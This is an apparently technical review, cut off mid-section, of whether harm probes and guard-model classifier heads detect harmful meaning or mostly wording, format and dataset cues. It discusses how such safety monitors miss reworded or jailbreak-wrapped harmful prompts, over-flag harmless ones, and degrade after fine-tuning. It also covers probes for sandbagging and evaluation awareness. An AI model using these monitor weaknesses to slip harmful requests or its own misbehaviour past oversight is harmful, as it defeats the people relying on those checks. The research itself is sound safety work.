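A naive Bayes classifier served as a baseline for the probes. It scores each word, and each sequence of two or three words, by how much more common it was in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones, then adds up the scores. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Wording alone therefore nearly separates these datasets, so a probe's 99% accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything deeper than wording. But the comparison doesn't show that the probes relied on wording, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different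 reasons.

A second experiment tested this by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models classified these rewrites as benign only 8% to 37% of the time. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites of two datasets so that they no longer had the form of a typical harmful prompt, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Most of the alarming content was already gone before the paraphrasing, so phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Vocabulary matters too. On the harmless prompts in the XSTest dataset, which include questions about how to "kill" a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

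These failures are largely due to the training data. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca or Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, so the training set contained few if any harmless requests phrased like AdvBench ones. Probes could therefore rely on phrasing without being penalised for it. Some rewrites are also strange because GPT-4o was instructed to pick similar-sounding words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

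The experiment therefore shows what these probes learned, but not what the features contain. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction. They asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered with 96.5% to 100% accuracy on two harmful and two harmless datasets. Those datasets were easy and unmodified, though, so asking about the rewritten prompts would have tested understanding better.

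### What an AUROC far below 0.5 means

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.10 still separates harmless from malicious prompts well, but in the wrong direction. It scores a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one nine times in ten. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.90, whereas a probe with no information would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

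Deleting words can cause this kind of reversal. Suppose a probe adds 3 to a prompt's score for the word "malware" and 1 for "hack". A malicious prompt about malware scores 3, and a harmless prompt about a kitchen hack scores 1. If the researcher deletes "malware" because it is the more predictive word, the malicious prompt drops to 0 and ranks below the harmless one. If every pair of malicious and harmless prompts follows this pattern, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

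The result is strong evidence that the probes' ranking depended on the deleted words. It is much weaker evidence that the features don't represent intent, because a strong misleading cue could hide any signal of intent. In the paper's pilot study, probes trained on malicious and benign prompts with the same vocabulary were substantially more robust on pairs of that kind, which again suggests that the training data was a large part of the problem.

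### Text that gives the behaviour away

Researchers commonly induce sandbagging by explicitly telling a model to underperform. They put this instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, and the model may then write out its plan in its reasoning. A probe can succeed by detecting either the instruction or the stated plan.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes depend on wording by filtering out tokens that give the behaviour away. This filtering is standard practice in tests of monitors that see only a model's output. Across sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on the unfiltered data, and 0.51 (barely better than guessing) for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Some of the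 difference may come from switching models.

A probe that detects an instruction to underperform is, in a sense, responding to meaning, because the instruction states what the model should do. But it detects nothing about the model beyond what the text reveals. This is less of a problem for harm probes, because harm is a property of the text.

Probes can also respond to layout. Some researchers have used probes to argue that language models recognise when they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* points out that benchmark questions tend to have a standard format, and tests probes on prompts that partly separate format from purpose. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts.

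### Same words, different meaning

XSTest is a fairer test of harm probes when both its safe and unsafe prompts are used. Its 200 unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words as its 250 safe ones. For example, a safe prompt about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos trained probes on this set using four base models and tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training data.

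The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, scored 0.728. A classifier using single words scored 0.679, and one using only prompt length scored 0.508. The probes beat the best text-only classifier on every held-out group of prompts for all four models, which is good evidence that they relied on how the words combine as well as which words were present.

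Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, an independent set with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The same probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 there, against 0.640 for the text classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B the margin was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded alarming. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca requests. A probe like this responds in large part to the appearance of danger, and a developer who tested it only against Alpaca, where its AUROC was 0.944 or higher, would not have noticed. (OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of the apparent errors may be mislabelled prompts.)

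Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, matched the topic as well as the vocabulary. Language models wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz reviewed each pair by hand. Difference-of-means probes on five models, fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca, scored 0.996 to 0.999 on a conventional test but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs.

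The scores of the two word-based classifiers fell much further on those pairs, from at least 0.976 to between 0.535 and 0.567. The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs, compared with 59% and 70% for the two classifiers. So the probes detect something about what the user is asking for, but far less reliably than the conventional test suggests.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found that probes had a larger advantage over a word-based classifier. On prompts from a source outside the training data, their harm probes scored 0.873 to 0.886, while the classifier scored 0.607.

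Translation seems an even better way to remove surface cues, since English keywords don't help a probe classify Amharic prompts. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. With AdvBench and Alpaca, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With XSTest, it was 0.993 in French and 0.964 in Mandarin, but only 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. An automatic measure rated translation quality nearly the same for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

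The high French and Mandarin scores don't prove that the probes recognise harmful meaning, because the test prompts were translations of the same 450 prompts used for training. With more features than examples, a probe can memorise its training prompts. It would then score well in any language where the model gives a sentence and its translation similar features. Those features would be similar because the sentences share a meaning, which need not have anything to do with harm.

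### Reusing a probe on a successor model

The harm probes that Tsatsos reused on fine-tuned models kept working on both XSTest and OR-Bench, even though the harm direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. On OR-Bench, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The rotation was 30.5 to 35.1 degrees in the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

A turn of 35 degrees is normal for these models. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and found that they turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models. The old probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to new ones. Under simple assumptions about how the two classes are spread, the expected range at these angles was only 82% to 86%, so part of the turn was probably in directions that the probes ignore.

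The fact that a probe still works after fine-tuning isn't evidence that it reads meaning. The fine-tuned model receives the same words as its base model, so a probe that detected only keywords could still work too.

### How shared cues imitate transfer

Now suppose a harm probe scores well on a deception dataset. One explanation is that both datasets contain the same cue, which is neither harm nor deception. If the cue occurs in a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, a probe that detects only the cue has

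AUROC = ½ + (p − q)/2

Suppose the cue is a role-play introduction that appears in 90% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones. The cue-only probe then scores 0.90 on harm. If the deception dataset uses the same template, with the introduction in 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest replies, the probe also scores 0.90 on deception. If the introduction is equally common in lies and honest replies, the same probe scores 0.50, and if the percentages are reversed, it scores 0.10.

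Datasets can easily share cues because researchers reuse the same sources. If a probe is trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested on a different harmful dataset and Alpaca again, only the harmful half of the test comes from a new source. Scores were nearly perfect in Schwarz's conventional test, but its new harmful prompts came from AdvBench, like the harmful prompts used in training. Cues can also be accidental. Li and colleagues found that item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels in an earlier version of their data.

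*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such cues matter for detecting malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. A linear classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's features identified a prompt's source dataset 89% of the time. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt correctly.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy also fell sharply on datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets can't be the whole cause. Even the lower scores may be too high, because holding out one dataset doesn't remove a cue that it shares with the others.

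Fomin then tried removing the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that detect malicious prompts, so it is hard to remove the former without damaging the latter. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

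Running a word-based classifier on the same transfer test as the probe would show whether shared wording could explain the result, but not whether shared format or topic could.

### Why thresholds fail on new data

A probe can rank prompts well on a new dataset and still make useless decisions there. Suppose the new prompts are shorter or more formal, and this shifts all their features by the same vector d. The probe's score becomes

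w · (x + d) + b = (w · x + b) + w · d

so every score moves by the same amount, w · d. If harmful prompts used to score 4 and 6 and harmless ones 0 and 2, a threshold of 3 was perfect. After a shift of −4, the harmful prompts score 0 and 2 and the harmless ones −4 and −2. The AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold catches nothing. A shift of +4 would make it flag everything.

In practice, probes have both missed harmful prompts and blocked harmless ones. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Schwarz's probes, with thresholds set to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts, wrongly blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs.

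The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. On those prompts, *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) reports false-alarm rates of 23%, 32.5% and 36% for probes on three models, and Wang and colleagues report 40% to 80%. A good result on XSTest therefore depends heavily on the probe's training data and threshold, and doesn't guarantee that the probe will correctly handle legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

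Shifted scores may also explain part of the worst result in *False Sense of Security*. Probes trained on one harmful dataset caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two others. Each test set contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy depended entirely on the threshold. But a shift can't explain everything, because one probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and 0.4% of the harmful AdvBench prompts. If it had ranked all the harmful prompts above the harmless ones, any threshold low enough to flag some of Dolly would have flagged all of AdvBench.

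Schwarz tested how much a new threshold helps. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the error rates on harmful and harmless requests was 23% to 33%. The scores of the two classes overlap, so no single threshold can fully separate them.

### The model's own refusals as a baseline

Chat models already refuse many harmful requests, so a harm probe is useful as a safeguard only if it catches requests that the model would answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 chat models with 38 versions of a probe, which differed in method, training data and the token whose features they used.

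The test set contained 2,248 requests whose wording suggested the wrong answer. Some were harmful requests in slang, in a persuasive argument or inside a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). Others were harmless requests inside a jailbreak or with violent-sounding words added. Any detector can catch more harmful requests by flagging more prompts, so Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. The median model refused 4.5% of harmless prompts.

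| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Word-based classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.65 | 24% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

Latent Guard, an existing method, compares a prompt's features with the average features of harmful and harmless prompts. The version that used features from just before the reply had 200 training prompts, and Llama Guard 3 had no extra training. The other classifiers had 4,000 training prompts each.

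At the end of the request, the linear probe did no better than the model's own refusals. It also roughly tied with a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small, separate model computes to summarise a sentence. The large model's features therefore offered little that a small text model couldn't, though the tie doesn't mean that the probe relies only on keywords, because sentence embeddings capture more than that. The clearest exception was persuasive framing, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's. The probe was also much better at ignoring violent-sounding words in harmless requests, but at the threshold set on those requests, it flagged 59% of harmless requests inside jailbreaks.

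Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful prompts when applied just before the reply. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt can't match both models' decisions. They built a statistic that is 0 for such a score and about 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, so at the later position it was partly detecting the model's decision to refuse.

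Two other results support this. A linear probe at the later position got worse when trained on more harm labels. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8 points more harmful requests than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. The study also identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses many. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Some of Latent Guard's extra catches were therefore requests that the model had refused, or partly refused, in wording the search missed.

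### How much of the signal is semantic?

The tests that control for wording give fairly consistent results. Each row below compares the probe's AUROC with that of the study's best word-based classifier on the same prompts.

| Study | Test prompts | Harm probe | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | XSTest, unseen prompt types | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| Tsatsos | OR-Bench | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |
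| Schwarz | Matched pairs | 0.70–0.86 | 0.57 |
| Li and colleagues | Outside source | 0.87–0.89 | 0.61 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Reworded requests | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The probes beat word-based classifiers in every row, by between 0.03 and 0.29, so they do more than count keywords. But none comes close to the 0.99 typical of standard benchmarks, and much of the difference must come from wording, format and topic. The semantic part also seems to reflect whether a request concerns something dangerous more than whether answering it would do harm. That would explain why the probes rarely flag ordinary requests but often flag legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

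The features support a finer distinction than these probes make. Classifiers that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs from three of the models had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. Word-based classifiers with the same training reached about 0.955, so even these pairs contained telltale wording. A difference-of-means probe that adjusted for correlations between features gave a more informative result. It was trained on 43 categories of harmful and harmless requests, with no matched pairs, and still scored 0.945 to 0.974 on the pairs.

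## When a frozen harm classifier gets a new head, which of them does the work?

Schwarz's classifiers did far better after training on matched pairs, even though the features they used stayed the same. A developer can similarly extend a guard model to another risk by giving it a new head. The developer then can't tell from a good score alone how much of it comes from the guard's harm training, the general-purpose model underneath, and the new labels.

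### Two experiments with SingGuard-NSFA

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of guard models that the Chinese company Ant Group built for AI agents. The models screen for operational threats: prompt injection (text that hijacks an agent with new instructions), malicious code, theft of sensitive information, dangerous use of tools, and requests that waste computing power. They do not cover violence, pornography or drugs.

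The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5 base models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on 935,405 user queries and 274,034 agent responses. The examples were generated by 74 open models, mostly as pairs of a risky text and a harmless lookalike, and labelled by larger Qwen models. The fine-tuned guard writes an analysis before it gives a verdict, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. For faster checks, the team froze the guard and trained one head per type of risk on the features of the input's last token, which cut the time to about 50 milliseconds. Each head has a hidden layer of 64 units, so on a model with 4,096 features it has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

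In one experiment, the team gave the frozen 9-billion-parameter guard a new head for ordinary content safety, which covers hate speech, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The head's F1 was 86.5 on queries and 87.1 on responses, compared with 87.4 and 88.0 for the best of 13 other models. The team concluded that the guard "learns generalizable risk-aware representations" that transfer to risks outside its training.

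The labelling instructions in the paper's appendix weaken this conclusion. Under these instructions, violent or pornographic text was to be labelled "no risk" unless it also met one of the agent-security definitions. If fine-tuning taught the guard anything about such text, it was to let it through. The guard probably saw little such text, because the examples came from agent-security definitions. So the new head may have relied mostly on what Qwen3.5 had already learned from ordinary text. The guard's training could still have helped, for example by making malicious intent easier for the head to detect. Training the same head on the original Qwen3.5 model would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

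The head also had an advantage over a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.1, which it outscored. The head's training data and the two test sets came from the same earlier Ant Group study, so it could learn how that study defined unsafe content, while a general-purpose model had to rely on its own definition.

In the other experiment, which went in the opposite direction, the team froze Llama Guard 3, a content-safety model, and trained heads on its features to detect agent-security risks. F1 on queries rose from 67.66 to 85.23, and recall, the share of risky queries caught, rose from 52.51% to 94.10%. Better use of the guard's features could explain these gains, but so could a lower threshold, a new definition of risk or the large number of labels.

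### How much a new threshold could do

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are risky:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flags only the clearest cases has high precision, low recall and a mediocre F1. Lowering its threshold can raise F1 a lot without improving how it ranks texts. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports the reverse problem in a small guard that flagged too much. On one dataset, the guard had a recall of 89.5% and a precision of 54%, and choosing a better threshold on separate data raised its F1 from about 67 to 75.

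Llama Guard 3 originally flagged agent queries sparingly. With the new heads, its precision fell from 95% to about 78%. The test set has 29,474 risky queries and 33,957 harmless ones, so the share of harmless queries flagged must have risen from about 2% to 23%.

These rates allow a rough estimate of what a new threshold could have done alone. Suppose the scores of risky texts and of harmless texts each follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is then

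d = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 2.3% becomes about −2. For queries, d was 0.06 + 1.99 = 2.05 for the original model and about 2.3 with the new heads. The heads separated the two groups only a little better. At a distance of 2.05, the best threshold would give an F1 of about 84.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3, F1 | Best threshold alone, estimated F1 | New heads, F1 |
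|---|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 67.7 | 84 | 85.2 |
| Agent responses | 83.6 | 86 | 92.4 |
| Queries from public datasets | 82.3 | 83 | 85.3 |

On this estimate, a threshold change could account for nearly all of the 17.6-point gain on queries. It could account for only about a third of the gain on responses, where recall rose from 77% to 94% while false alarms rose only from about 7% to 9%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the middle column could be off by several points. The team could have made this estimate unnecessary by reporting AUROC, because Llama Guard 3 gives a probability for the word "unsafe" as well as a verdict.

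The third test set shows why F1 scores should be compared with a baseline. The team built it from five public agent-security datasets, and 67% of its queries are risky, so a detector that flags every query would have an F1 of 80.5. With the new heads, Llama Guard 3 scored 85.3 while flagging about 64% of the harmless queries.

### New definitions and many labels

Llama Guard 3 sorts harms into 14 categories, such as violent crime and hate. A request that an agent reveal its system prompt is a risk under Ant Group's definitions, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of them. If Llama Guard 3 labels the request safe, that counts as a miss on the test, even though the model may have applied its own policy correctly. The new heads, however, learned the test's definition of risk from their training labels.

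A classifier can score much higher after learning a benchmark's definition of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets under a single list of 15 unsafe categories. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 69.9 for detecting unsafe conversations under the new labels. After fine-tuning on part of the relabelled data, it scored 90.5 on the rest. This gain of about 20 points is similar to the one on Ant Group's queries.

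The fine-tuned model's F1 was 66.1 on two sources that Mo and colleagues left out of training. That score overstates the loss, because F1 falls when unsafe examples are rare, and they make up less than 7% of one of the two sources. Accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 84.8%. Fine-tuning also changed the whole model, so the 20-point difference reflects both a new definition and new features.

Ant Group trained its heads on an unusually large number of labeled examples. The five query heads each had between 54,000 (for wasted computing power) and 655,000 (for theft of sensitive information). With that much data, a head with 262,000 parameters can learn much of the task on its own, which is the problem control tasks were designed to expose.

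Labels alone can't explain the results, though, because the same kind of head trained on the same data scored very differently on different frozen models.

| Frozen model under the heads | Queries, F1 | Responses, F1 | Public datasets, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 85.2 | 92.4 | 85.3 |
| SingGuard-NSFA, 0.8 billion | 94.1 | 97.8 | 88.2 |
| SingGuard-NSFA, 9 billion | 96.4 | 98.2 | 91.2 |

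The smallest SingGuard model did better than Llama Guard 3 on all three sets despite having a tenth of its parameters, so its features must be better suited to the task. However, the SingGuard models had trained on the same agent-security examples before the team froze them, and they come from a newer family of base models. The comparison therefore shows that training a model on a property makes that property easier for a head to detect, but not whether training on harm makes other properties easier to detect.

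### What harm training adds for detecting harm

A matched-base control exists for harm itself. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SIREN, a classifier that uses features from every layer of a frozen language model. They average each layer's features over all tokens and train a linear probe for each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They keep the features with the largest weights and scale each layer by its probe's validation performance. A small neural network then classifies the text from the combined features. On a 4-billion-parameter model, SIREN has about 14 million trainable parameters.

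Jiao and colleagues mainly compare SIREN on general-purpose models with guard models that other developers fine-tuned from the same base models. On Llama-3.1-8B, SIREN's average F1 over seven harm benchmarks was 86.3, while Llama Guard 3 scored 77.0. In an appendix, they also train SIREN on the guards' internal features. They present this as a way to improve an existing guard, but it also shows what harm training did to the features.

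| Classifier | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The guard model's own verdict | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| SIREN on the general-purpose model | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| SIREN on the guard model | 87.1 | 87.6 |

Replacing the guard's verdict with SIREN, while keeping the same features, added 10.1 points for the Llama models and 4.2 for the Qwen models. Replacing general-purpose features with the guard's features added 0.8 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Harm training therefore did very little to help a new classifier detect harm. It might help even less with properties further from harm, but nobody has shown that it does.

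The comparison with the guards' verdicts favors SIREN, which trained on 236,528 examples from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks and so learned how each one defines harm. The guards applied their developers' policies, which fit some benchmarks badly. For example, the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B had a precision of 90% on the BeaverTails benchmark but a recall of only 54%, the same pattern as in Ant Group's experiment. Familiarity with the benchmarks doesn't fully explain SIREN's advantage, because it also beat the guards on harmful reasoning traces from a source it had not trained on, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter models.

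This objection doesn't apply to the last two rows, because SIREN had the same training data in both. But the difference of 0.8 or 0.9 points between them comes from a single random seed, so some or all of it may be noise. Also, with more than 200,000 labels, a classifier may do well on either set of features, which would hide any advantage that harm training gives when labels are scarce.

### How much of the model needs retraining

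In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues addressed the same question by varying how much of a model they trained to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on a set that included disguises absent from training and real attacks by human testers. They measured the share of harmful prompts caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, averaged on a logarithmic scale so that the lowest rates counted as much as the higher ones.

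Retraining only the last layer of a large chat model worked about as well as training a separate classifier that needs a quarter of the large model's compute to run. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the results, and all these versions did slightly worse than a model fully retrained to detect harm. The chat model's existing features were therefore nearly good enough for this kind of harm.

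The partly retrained models had a much higher loss on prompts like those in the training set than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's features helped the detectors generalise in a way that was not apparent from the training data. If so, testing on data similar to the training set would overstate the value of retraining the whole network. This may apply to Ant Group's test sets, which came from nearly the same process as its training data.

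The study also compared linear probes. Two of them had identical weights and differed only in how they combined information across tokens. One averaged the features over the whole prompt, and did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which costs 0.6% as much to run as the large model. The other scored each token, s, and updated a running average, m:

m(new) = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × m(old)

The prompt's score was the highest value of m. This probe's performance fell between that of classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much as the large model.

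Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 in a row score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.02. A harmless prompt of 50 tokens with one stray score of 1 has the same average. The running average reaches almost exactly 1 on the long prompt but 0.5 on the short one, so it distinguishes the two prompts. Changing the head can therefore improve detection without new labels or different features.

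### Kinds of harm left out of training

If harm training gives a model a general representation of risk, a harm classifier should recognise kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. Islam and Surdeanu tested this with WildGuardMix, a dataset that sorts unsafe prompts by topic. They removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data and compared the resulting model with one trained on all the topics. Both models were trained with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

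| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

They conclude that the model learned higher-level signs of unsafe behaviour rather than merely memorising words tied to each topic. The first three rows fit that explanation, but shared wording could explain them more simply. Prompts about hate speech, cyberattacks and other remaining topics share a lot of vocabulary and phrasing with prompts about violence and fraud, so the model may have already seen most of the relevant cues.

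Copyright is different because a request for the full text of a novel contains nothing alarming, and whether it is a violation depends on who owns the book. Many lies and most backdoor triggers also look harmless, so the 25-point drop is probably a better guide to them than the other three results.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the features from that of the head, because Islam and Surdeanu trained all of DeBERTa, a small text encoder, together with its classifier head. They also didn't train a new head on the missing topics. A new head trained on a few hundred copyright examples might have recovered most of the lost performance, which would mean that the features were adequate and the only problem was that the original head didn't use them.

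### What training keeps and what it can discard

Training on one label gives a network little reason to preserve anything else in its last layer. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" depends on the final feature vector h through

p = σ(u · h)

where u is the difference between the output vectors for the two words, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (This ignores all other words the model could produce.) If y is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one, the slope of the training loss with respect to h is

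(p − y) u

Training therefore pushes the final features back and forth along the single direction u. When h has 4,096 numbers, training does not directly push the features along the other 4,095 independent directions. A distinction such as honest versus deceptive can remain in those directions because nothing removes it.

Training on harm labels does nothing to preserve other information in the features. Each update changes weights that help compute all the features, so the directions that encode other properties shift too. The harm loss could be just as low if all unsafe texts had the same final vector and all safe texts shared a different one, in which case the features would encode only the verdict. Fine-tuning as short as the original Llama Guard's is unlikely to remove that much.

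Features in earlier layers have more varied uses, because many later computations depend on them. Researchers saw this effect in image recognition long before they built guard models. In *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained networks on half of a large set of image categories, froze the first few layers and trained new layers above them for the other half. Features from the first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Features from later layers transferred less well, partly because they had become specific to the original categories.

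Language models show a similar decline near the output. On Qwen3-4B, Jiao and colleagues found that linear probes for harm did best in the middle layers, with an average F1 of about 79, and worse in the last layer. In Anthropic's study, probe quality stayed high until the final layer. Combining all layers raised SIREN's score on Qwen3-4B to 86.7, so different layers seem to contribute different information, although SIREN's more powerful final classifier may also explain some of the gain.

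Both measurements come from general-purpose models, whose last layers prepare to predict the next word. The decline reflects that preparation, not training on harm labels. The best evidence on what guard models keep comes from Jiao and Anderson's agent study, in which the guards' features separated safe from unsafe tool use almost as well as general-purpose models' features did. Harm training may therefore have removed a little of that information, but it did not erase it.

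Token position also matters for new heads. Llama Guard 3 produces its verdict straight after the last token of its input, so the features there should be highly specialised. A SingGuard model begins a written analysis at that point and may need to keep more detail available. This could be another reason Ant Group's heads did better on its own models than on Llama Guard 3. Heads on Llama Guard 3's middle layers might have narrowed the gap.

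### When harmless fine-tuning damages a guard

Companies sometimes fine-tune a guard model again to suit a particular business, and this can damage its verdicts even when the new data is harmless. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, going through the data three times. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and counted refusals by searching for set phrases. They also measured how well the last layer separated harmful from harmless prompts:

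separation = distance between the two average vectors / (spread of harmful + spread of harmless)

| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 |

After fine-tuning, WildGuard's refusals almost disappeared, but its features separated the two groups as well as before. Hossain and colleagues infer that fine-tuning disrupted only the decision made from those features. If they are right, a new head could restore the lost function without retraining the network. Tsatsos's harm probes also kept working on fine-tuned models, which supports this inference.

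The evidence is weak, however. Counting refusals doesn't measure how well a guard model labels prompts, which is its job. Llama Guard 3 "refused" only one of 20 harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and three afterwards, which probably reflects the phrase search more than the model. A larger test, on four attack benchmarks, found that WildGuard gave harmful replies to 9.2% of prompts before and 17.1% after, but this test also treated the guard as a chatbot. A good separation score is also easy to get, because the score compares 38 blunt requests about weapons, fraud and the like with 20 factual questions, which differ in wording as well as in harm.

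After Granite Guardian was fine-tuned, the distance between the two averages was 0.00, and so was the similarity between the new features and the original ones. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a complete collapse, and argue that guards are brittle because they concentrate safety in a few directions. But even a badly damaged model should give different prompts somewhat different vectors, and a numerical fault that made all the features zero could also produce these figures. The finding needs replication before anyone bases a theory of brittleness on it.

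### The same head on three networks

To test how much of the result comes from the frozen classifier and how much from its new head, researchers could start with three versions of one network. The first is the base model, and the second is fine-tuned on harm labels. The third is fine-tuned on the same texts for the same number of steps, but with arbitrary labels, for example by giving each topic a random label. Each label should cover equally many harmful texts, so that the third network can't learn to detect harm by accident. Shuffling the labels across all the texts would be a poor choice, because it would teach the network only to memorise individual texts.

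The researchers then freeze all three networks and train the same linear head on each, using labels for another property such as deception. In this data, harmful and harmless texts should be equally likely to be deceptive, since otherwise a head could predict deception by detecting harm. They repeat the training with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels, choose the layer using separate data each time, and test the heads on texts from another source.

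If harm training prepares the features for detecting deception, the results might look like this. The numbers in this table and the next are invented.

| Deception labels | Base model, AUROC | Harm-trained, AUROC | Arbitrarily trained, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The harm-trained network reaches 0.86 with 1,000 labels, and the base model needs 10,000 to match it. The network trained on arbitrary labels does no better than the base model, so neither the extra training nor familiarity with the texts can explain the difference. This result would be valuable to a safety team, which may have only a few hundred confirmed cases of a model deceiving someone.

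If the head and its labels do the work, the columns should barely differ (invented numbers again):

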